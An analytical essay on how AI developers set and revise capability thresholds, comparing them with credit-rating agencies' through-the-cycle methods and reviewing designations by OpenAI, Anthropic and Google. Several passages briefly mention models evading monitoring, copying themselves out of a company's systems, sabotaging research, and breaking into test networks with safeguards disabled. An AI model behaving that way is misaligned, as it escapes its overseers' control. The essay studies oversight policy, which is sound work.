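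Perplexity has no known perfect score, which makes it attractive as models approach the maximum scores on other tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers across the industry should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

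OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects the next set of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

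Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Such a limit is itself a tier boundary. The fine scale shows how far a model is from the limit, but a model just short of it and one just past it would still get different treatment.

#### A sevenfold acceleration

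OpenAI's figures illustrate what a continuous measure can add. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, across the 13 models OpenAI had included, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Suppose a developer's loss stood at 0.76 and the agreed limit was 0.70. The developer would reach the limit in almost three years at the old rate and in less than five months at the new one, but its tier label would be the same in both cases.

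The cause of the acceleration is open to dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the steep fall reflects catching up and may not continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training. OpenAI also admits that its test set of code is small.

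Epoch AI's index shows no similar break in 2026. On 5 December, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, which might explain the difference (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). For now, two continuous measures of AI progress differ on whether it has suddenly sped up, so a framework that used only one would depend heavily on which one its author chose.

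#### Kaplan's reply

In early December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

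| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also scored differently, at 130, 133 and 140, despite almost identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

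In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Ivanov predicted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their perplexity and release dates. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (range 35% to 75%). If leading private models behaved the same way, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could well be smaller, because developers would move effort from pretraining to later training.

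Kaplan expects them to do that and considers it a danger. Reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of model behaviour that people did not intend, in which case the limit would lower the number while increasing the risk it was meant to contain. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed training environments to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones. A developer might also have good technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens,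 and an auditor could find it hard to tell whether such a change was cheating.

A company has much less control over its distance to default than a developer would have over its perplexity figure. Distance to default depends partly on the company's share price, which investors set, and they lose money if they get it wrong. Under the perplexity proposal, each developer would measure its own model on its own private code, so outsiders could not check the figures or compare them between developers.

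Some of these faults have remedies. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. They support even a simple limit because it would slow development, and developers could improve the limit later. Pachocki had acknowledged the problems of comparison and of progress outside pretraining, and never proposed perplexity as the sole measure. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would verify the results. Both sides want several measures and differ mainly on how much weight to give to loss.

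### Estimating the harm itself

All these measures are proxies for risk. A framework could instead set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the estimated probability and size of harm (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). For example, a developer might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

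Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk the developer is willing to accept. Stating the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to find reasons later why a particular release is safe enough. It also helps the developer divide its safety spending consistently between risks and avoids committing to particular safeguards too early.

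The main drawback is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Suppose a developer multiplies four quantities: the number of attempted attacks a year, the share of attackers who get past its safeguards, the extra chance of success that the model gives them, and the chance that a successful attack causes severe harm. If each quantity could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If the estimate were one in 1,000, the true figure could then be anywhere from one in 9,000 to nine in 1,000. If all four quantities were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 81.

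A risk threshold also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that decision.

They recommend using both types of threshold at different stages. A developer first chooses an acceptable level of risk, then works out which capabilities would exceed it and makes those its capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, it bases decisions about particular models mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to assess. This also means the developer makes its most uncertain judgement when it writes the framework, which gives outsiders time to challenge it. If each decision depended on a new risk estimate, the developer would make that judgement when it wanted to release the model.

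### What a number beside the tier would add

A number without outcome data can still rank models and show how fast they are improving, but it can't show how likely severe harm is. A score is also only weakly linked to particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as observing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Readers are most likely to place false confidence in a developer's judgement when it is expressed as a probability of harm. "A 0.3% chance of severe harm" looks like a probability of default, and readers may assume that similar evidence supports it. An index score or a count of completed tasks is less likely to mislead them, because it isn't presented as a measure of harm. Replacing the tier with such a score would solve little, since someone would still have to decide which score requires a change in safeguards.

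Reporting a score alongside the tier, though, can restore some of the information lost by grouping. Suppose a developer reports that its new model is below High in biology and completed 11 of 20 test tasks, while its predecessor completed 7. The label alone would hide a possible rise in ability. The error ranges overlap, at about 32% to 77% for the new model and 15% to 59% for the old one, so the rise could also be due to chance. Readers would need to know the test's maximum score and which version of the model was tested. For instance, OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a version with special access for defensive work, while most customers use a more restricted version.

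In credit analysis, combining ratings with default probabilities helps because the two draw on partly different information. But a developer that publishes a tier and the test score behind it is only giving the same evidence in more detail. If its testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, the tier and the score will both be too low. An estimate from an outside evaluator using different tests would be more likely to expose that error.

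## When to move something to another tier: what rating delays cost

A developer with a good estimate of a model's abilities still has to decide how soon to act on it. Rating agencies deliberately act slowly. A company's finances can worsen for months before its rating changes, and economists have measured how long this delay lasts and how much it reduces the accuracy of ratings and increases their stability.

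### Why agencies hold ratings steady

People act on ratings, and some of those actions are expensive to undo. In *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, a Moody's paper, Cantor and Mann (2006) give the example of a fund that has to sell any bond downgraded below investment grade. If the rating recovers a month later and the fund buys the bond back, it has paid trading costs twice for nothing.

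Fast downgrades can also deepen a financial crisis. Many funds and banks follow similar rules, so a wave of downgrades can make them all sell at once. This can leave weak companies unable to borrow and help cause the defaults that the downgrades predicted.

An agency also risks its reputation when it changes a rating, because a downgrade soon followed by an upgrade looks careless even if the company's condition did change twice. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, looked for this effect in Moody's own share price from 1998 to 2010. On the 90 days when Moody's reversed a rating change made in the previous three months, its shares fell by an average of 0.41%, and the losses added up to 31% of Moody's market value. When a company defaulted soon after holding an investment-grade rating, Moody's shares did not consistently fall. Shareholders thus punished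 reversals more reliably than missed defaults, which gives an agency a reason to wait even when waiting makes its ratings worse.

Investors may not want this much stability. *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) cites a 1998 survey in which 70% of investors thought ratings should reflect recent changes in risk, even changes likely to reverse within a year. In January 2002, soon after the energy company Enron collapsed, Moody's proposed to change its ratings faster. It then held more than 35 meetings with investors, regulators and borrowers (who have an obvious interest in slow downgrades), concluded that participants preferred stable ratings, and kept its old policy.

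### Ignoring temporary changes and changing ratings reluctantly

Agencies describe their ratings as "through the cycle", and they keep them stable in two ways. They ignore changes in a company's condition that they expect to be temporary, such as a fall in profits during a recession. Even when a change seems lasting, they wait until it is large and then move the rating only part of the way. A point-in-time estimate uses all current information and is not adjusted to keep it stable.

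Ignoring temporary changes takes skill, because the agency has to know which changes will last. Without that skill, calling a change "temporary" could be an excuse for reviewing ratings too rarely. In *Can rating agencies look through the cycle?*, Löffler tested for this skill by comparing Moody's ratings with default probabilities based on share prices. When a rating was better than the current probability implied, the probability tended to fall over the next three years, so Moody's had at least some ability to tell lasting changes from temporary ones.

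Reluctance to change ratings requires no such skill, and it delays a rating change even when every change in credit quality is permanent. Löffler (2002), *Avoiding the rating bounce*, explains why an agency might still want it. In Löffler's model, credit quality moves at random across 17 grades. A company that has just crossed a boundary has a 50% chance of being back on the old side a year later, and only an 18% chance of having crossed the next boundary too. To keep the chance of a reversal within a year below 20%, the agency has to wait until the company is more than nine-tenths of a grade past the boundary.

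The 20% rule delays downgrades for a long time. Löffler simulated companies that started at BB with a 0.94% chance of default within a year. Under the rule, the typical company's chance of default had reached 1.65% by the month before its downgrade. An agency that had no such rule but reviewed its ratings only twice a year would have downgraded sooner, at about 1.16%.

### Altman and Rijken's model

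Agencies don't publish an exact rule for holding ratings back, so Altman and Rijken reconstructed one from S&P's ratings of 1,629 companies between 1981 and 2001. Their model repeats four steps every quarter:

1. A formula estimates the rating that the company's current figures would normally earn from the agency. The figures are working capital, retained earnings and operating profit (each relative to total assets), the market value of the shares relative to what the company owes, the company's size, and the number of years since its first rating.
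2. The model compares this estimate with the published rating.
3. If the gap is smaller than about 1.8 notches, the rating stays where it is.
4. If the gap is larger, the rating moves, but it closes only 70% of the gap for a downgrade or 60% for an upgrade.

Altman and Rijken chose these numbers because they made the simulated ratings behave most like the real ones. S&P's analysts presumably never measured a gap of 1.8 notches, but the imitation is close, with 5.4% of the simulated ratings changing in an average quarter, compared with 5.6% of S&P's.

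Without the reluctance in steps 3 and 4, 27% of ratings would have changed each quarter. If the formula had also responded to temporary changes, about 40% would have changed. Ignoring temporary changes and moving reluctantly together made rating changes about seven times rarer. Most of the reduction came from reluctance, but how much is uncertain. *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) also found reluctance more important, but the journal version of the later study, *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (2005), reports only a 3.5-fold reduction and attributes it equally to the two causes. Both 2005 versions give the same 1.8-notch rule.

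Because each downgrade closes only part of the gap, downgrades also tend to come in series. In the two years after a downgrade, S&P's ratings fell by a further 0.3 notches on average. The chance of an upgrade in the six months after a downgrade was 1.4%, compared with 4.8% normally.

### A decline, quarter by quarter

Suppose a company starts exactly at A and its estimated quality falls by half a notch every quarter. The rating level in the model can be fractional, and the last column of the table rounds it to the nearest grade.

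| Quarter | Estimated quality, notches below A | Gap before any change | Rating level, notches below A | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | A- |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | A- |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | A- |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | BBB |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 | BBB |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | BBB |
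| 10 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 | BBB- |
| 11 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | BBB- |
| 12 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 | BBB- |
| 13 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 5.9 | BB |

The rating does not move for three quarters. In the fourth, the gap between the rating level and the estimate of the company's quality reaches 2.0 notches, so the level falls by 70% of that, or 1.4 notches. The remaining gap of 0.6 notches then starts to grow again. By quarter 10 the company's quality has fallen to BB+, which is speculative grade, but the published rating stays investment grade until quarter 13. Once the pattern settles, the rating level trails the estimate by about 1.1 notches on average, which is a delay of about seven months at this rate of decline.

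Suppose the company weakens for only three quarters and then recovers at the same speed. The gap never exceeds 1.5 notches, so the published rating stays at A. A rating that followed the estimate would have fallen and risen again, and some investors would have sold the company's bonds for no good reason.

### What the delay costs

The real delays were about as long as the one in the example. Altman and Rijken compared S&P's ratings with point-in-time ratings from a formula that predicts default within a year. S&P's downgrades came 0.56 years later on average, and its upgrades 0.79 years later.

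They compared accuracy using a ratio like the Gini ratio in S&P's default studies. (Hilscher and Wilson's measure starts at 50% for a random ordering instead of zero, so a 6-point difference here is about 3 points on their scale.) The table shows where the differences between S&P's ratings and the point-in-time ratings came from.

| Cause | Delay to downgrades, years | Delay to upgrades, years | One-year accuracy, points | Six-year accuracy, points |
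|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring temporary changes | 0.42 | 0.18 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Changing ratings reluctantly | 0.32 | 0.58 | −4 | −2 |
| S&P's better or earlier information | −0.18 | 0.03 | +2 | +3.5 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.79 | −6 | +1 |

(The first two figures for downgrades follow Altman and Rijken's detailed results. Their summary table has them the other way round.)

The loss of 6 points at one year is far larger than chance would explain, but the gain of 1 point at six years is within the margin of error. S&P made up the loss over six years because it knew more about the companies than the formula did, not because its ratings were stable. Both ways of slowing the ratings reduced accuracy at both horizons. The comparison leaves out the outlooks and watchlists that agencies use to warn of possible changes, so investors had somewhat more notice than the ratings alone gave them.

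Cantor and Mann found a similar trade-off at Moody's between 1999 and 2005. Ratings based on share prices changed 18 times as often as Moody's own ratings, and their one-year accuracy was 84.6%, compared with slightly over 80% for Moody's. To make the price-based ratings about as stable as Moody's, Cantor and Mann had to ignore every gap of less than five notches, which left those ratings slightly less accurate than Moody's. Moody's had an interest in this result, and Cantor and Mann accept that a more sophisticated rule might have done better.

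They also compared two ways of waiting. One version changed a rating only when the gap was large, and the other only when the gap had lasted several months. Waiting for a large gap produced more stable ratings at any given level of accuracy.

Not every study finds that more stable ratings are less accurate. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (Kiff and Kisser, 2018) found no evidence of this trade-off in a large set of through-the-cycle ratings that banks had made for their own use. AI developers also grade for their own use, so this result may be as relevant to them as the evidence from the rating agencies. How much delay reduces accuracy probably depends on how the rater works and which measure its ratings are compared with.

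Altman and Rijken's data also suggest that investors could keep a stable official rating and lose less accuracy by using a faster, point-in-time rating alongside it. They averaged each company's S&P rating with a point-in-time rating and ranked the companies by the result. Over three years, the combined rating had an accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 73.0% for S&P's ratings and 72.6% for the point-in-time ratings alone.

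### Enron and Lehman Brothers

Enron's bankruptcy illustrates how late a rating change can be. S&P rated Enron BBB+ from December 1995 until 1 November 2001, when it lowered the rating to BBB. It cut the rating to BBB- on 9 November and then straight to B- on 28 November, according to the 2002 *Testimony of Ronald M. Barone*, the S&P manager responsible for the rating. By the day of the last downgrade, Enron's shares were trading at just over a dollar, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters*. Enron went bankrupt four days later.

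S&P lowered its rating of the investment bank Lehman Brothers from A+ to A on 2 June 2008. On 9 September it announced a possible further downgrade, but Sprinzen and Azarchs (2008), in *Lehman Brothers Ratings Placed On Watch Negative; Capital-Raising Uncertainty Cited*, still described the bank's near-term liquidity as satisfactory. The next day, Moody's (2008) put its equivalent rating, A2, under review without saying which way it might move, because a stronger company might buy Lehman. When Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, S&P's rating was still five notches above speculative grade.

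Neither case proves that agencies are too slow in general. Barone testified that Enron had disguised loans as hedges and lied to S&P about its finances, so a faster agency using the same accounts would also have been misled. CFO reported that S&P defended its Lehman rating by arguing that a loss of confidence had destroyed the bank in a way that analysis of its fundamentals could not have predicted. A fair test would also count companies whose share prices collapsed and then recovered while their ratings stayed the same.

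### Fluctuation and trend

Delay is most useful when changes often reverse. In one variant of Löffler's simulations, credit quality tends to return to its starting point. This makes reversals more likely, so an agency that wants to avoid them has to wait longer. With a 20% limit on reversals within six months, the typical BB company's chance of default reached 1.60% before its downgrade, compared with 1.30% when quality moved purely at random.

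A steady trend has the opposite effect. Suppose quality still moves at random but also drifts in one direction by one grade a year. An issuer that has just reached a boundary then has about an 18% chance of being back on the old side a year later, which is below Löffler's limit of 20%, so the agency has no reason to wait. A drift of half a grade a year reduces the necessary margin from about 0.93 of a grade to 0.43.

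The abilities of leading AI models look much more like the case with a strong trend. Like the agency in the quarter-by-quarter example, a developer that applied Altman and Rijken's rule to its successive models would make each change of tier late, and the delay would rarely prevent a reversal. Even a single model seldom becomes less capable after release, and better tools can make it more capable.

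The other reasons for holding ratings steady apply only partly to AI. A downgrade can push a company towards default, but moving a model to a higher tier doesn't make it more capable. A developer that strengthens its safeguards too early may lose revenue it can't recover, but the loss is limited because the next model will probably need the same safeguards anyway. Developers, like rating agencies, have reputations to protect, and it would be embarrassing to announce a dangerous capability and then retract the claim. But a developer also earns money by waiting, so outsiders have more reason to question its delays than a rating agency's.

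Noisy tests still give a developer some reason to wait. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50, the test has a typical error of 10 points and a new model scores 52. On that evidence alone, there is a 42% chance that the model's true ability is below the threshold. If the developer ran three more independent tests and the average stayed at 52, the chance would still be 34%. If the developer's models were improving by 20 points a year, a successor released six months later would probably score about 62 and be over the threshold whatever the extra tests showed. The true chance for the current model is probably below 42%, because tests of AI models tend to underestimate their abilities.

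A short wait is easier to justify than a long one, because a few weeks may be enough to repeat a test, look for leaked answers or let an outside evaluator try to reproduce the result. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the uncertainty about a leading model's score equals about two months of progress in either direction. If a threshold were a score on that index and a developer waited much longer than two months for a more exact figure, leading models would probably improve by more than the uncertainty the developer was trying to reduce.

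Cantor and Mann's comparison of the two ways of waiting suggests that a developer should act on a score far above the threshold without waiting to see whether it lasts. The parallel is imperfect because a share price combines the judgements of many investors, while a single faulty test can produce a very high score. A quick check for faults is therefore still sensible, but the developer can strengthen its safeguards while it checks.

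Developers have more reason to be reluctant about moving a model to a lower tier. A fall in the model's score is more likely to come from a poorly run test than from a real loss of ability, and if someone steals the model after the developer relaxes security, restoring the security won't get it back. A framework could therefore require much stronger evidence for lowering a tier than for raising one. S&P's ratings were mildly asymmetric in the same way, closing 70% of the gap when a company weakened but only 60% when it improved.

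## Whether AI tiers have lagged: the record since 2023

An AI tier can fall behind a model's abilities in three ways. Evidence can arrive late, because a study takes months or because the available tests are too easy to show how capable the model is. A developer can have the evidence but be slow to make a designation, meaning a decision to treat the model as having reached a threshold. Or the developer can reword the threshold as its models approach it, so that a model that would have crossed the old threshold stays below the new one.

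Credit ratings lag mostly because agencies are slow to change them once they have the relevant information. In Altman and Rijken's figures, S&P's information about companies shortened the delay before downgrades, while its reluctance to act on that information caused the delay. In AI, late evidence has so far caused more trouble than slowness in assigning tiers once the evidence is available.

### The first designations

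In the table, "not ruled out" means the developer could not show that the model was below the threshold but had not concluded that it was above it.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Grounds | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Gains in relevant knowledge | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Not ruled out |
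| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning for weapons, below the critical level | Technical knowledge in some scenarios | Warning reached |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Not ruled out |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Internal tests and expert assessments | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Crossed |
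| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated research | Overall pace of progress and expected future models | Crossed |

Developers moved Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex up a tier before they knew whether the models belonged there, whereas a rating agency in doubt leaves the rating unchanged.

Google has been slower either to reach its research thresholds or to recognize that it has reached them. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's critical levels for machine learning research as "not reached". FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

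### OpenAI's cyber designations

OpenAI published dates for most of the steps in its 2026 cyber designations, so the delay is fairly easy to measure. In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only the goal.

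Models improved a good deal within the High tier. In the spring GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company network with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran the simulation, also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. At one doubling every 4.7 months, task length would nearly triple in the seven months from February to September, with no change of label until the end.

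On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, and immediately tightened its controls on the model. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed in the High tier. After more tests, OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

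OpenAI therefore took a few days to conclude from test results that Astra might be Critical, and another 26 days to make a formal designation. S&P's downgrades lagged point-in-time ratings by 0.56 years, or about 204 days, which is nearly eight times as long as those 26 days. But AI capabilities change faster than corporate finances. At the institute's February rate, the length of task a model can complete grows by about 13% in 26 days and would grow 2.7-fold in 204 days, so a delay that investors have tolerated for decades would be far too long for a cyber threshold.

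This comparison favors OpenAI, because the 26 days start from OpenAI's own conclusion. Altman and Rijken had a separate formula that rated every company every quarter, so they could tell when a downgrade was due. No such formula exists for Astra, which may have had the relevant abilities for some time before anyone ran the right test. OpenAI's staff were already using it when the results came in.

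### The UK institute's test

The AI Security Institute later tested Astra on a harder network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose designers modelled likely threats, reviewed its security and did not deliberately add a way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

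GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). With 11 successes in 11 completed runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 76%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

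These results support the distinction OpenAI drew between Sol and Astra. Zero Energy comes close to directly testing the second condition for Critical, an end-to-end attack on a well-protected target. But it is only one network, nobody was defending it, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

The institute published the results on 1 December, three months after the designation, so Astra's success can't show whether OpenAI acted in time. Sol's failure is more useful, because a break-in by Sol would probably have meant that OpenAI was leaving a Critical model in the High tier.

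Results were more mixed in another outside test, in which the security company Irregular had both models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on Easy challenges, 17% and 39% on Hard ones, and zero for both on Elite ones. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Astra's failures on the Elite set are consistent with its Critical designation, since the threshold requires success against "many" systems, not all. But they suggest that a later model in the Critical tier could be more capable than Astra, the first one placed there.

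### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Good evidence is harder to get in biology. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its framework in February 2026, it explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, presumably because making a weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

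To settle the matter, it supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

If a trial lasts nine months and the developer releases a better model every three, the results will describe a model three generations old. A company's annual accounts are also out of date when they appear, but they still describe the same company. If the tested model gave people dangerous help, its successors almost certainly can too, so a slow trial can confirm, long after the event, that models have crossed a threshold. But if the tested model gave none, its successors still might, so the trial can't show that the latest model is below the threshold.

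Anthropic reduced the risk of waiting by activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before it knew whether its model had reached the threshold. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But it reports that its uncertainty, though reason enough to take precautions with its own model, made "a weak external case".

Anthropic has since sounded more worried. Webull reported that in August the company was acting as though its models could significantly help people make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves people's performance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei adds that the company had blocked possible attempts to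 misuse its models for biological weapons. He may have meant different trials from the one Anthropic found ambiguous in February.

The designation came early enough, but for eleven months the precautionary safeguards gave less protection than Anthropic believed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed throughout that time. Anthropic then raised its earlier risk rating for known weapons.

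Tests of research ability have had a similar problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR relied instead on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

### Thresholds that changed as models approached

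Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times and has explained most of the changes in its changelog. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint. When a model reaches a checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up its preparations, but stronger safeguards are no longer automatically required. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

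*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the old policy also aimed to contain a model that might try to copy itself out of the company's systems, while the revised one covered only security against theft. This difference mattered little at ASL-3. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic further narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risks in question.

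#### Research automation

The threshold for automated research has changed most. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, a lower one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic (2026) determined in its log of policy updates on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

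Two weeks later Anthropic published its rewritten framework. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, which was the one Anthropic's models were closest to crossing. But the company now reports regularly on the risk of sabotage by its models, which is roughly what that threshold would have required.

In April Anthropic clarified the remaining threshold. In February it had described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change minor.

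The two readings are far apart. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace needs an 81-fold gain, so if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra roughly estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold. On the reading that Anthropic rejected, a twofold speed-up would have been enough.

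The July revision dealt with a different case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools keep it steady. The tools have then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress at a steady pace might never accelerate.

#### Weapons

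In May Anthropic also reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred or so. Under the March 2025 version, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It is hard to tell which version is easier to meet, because the new one is based on a scarce skill and the old one on a type of attacker.

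#### Reasons and suspicions

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Nathan Calvin objects that the February rewrite dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei, replying to Calvin's list of complaints, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

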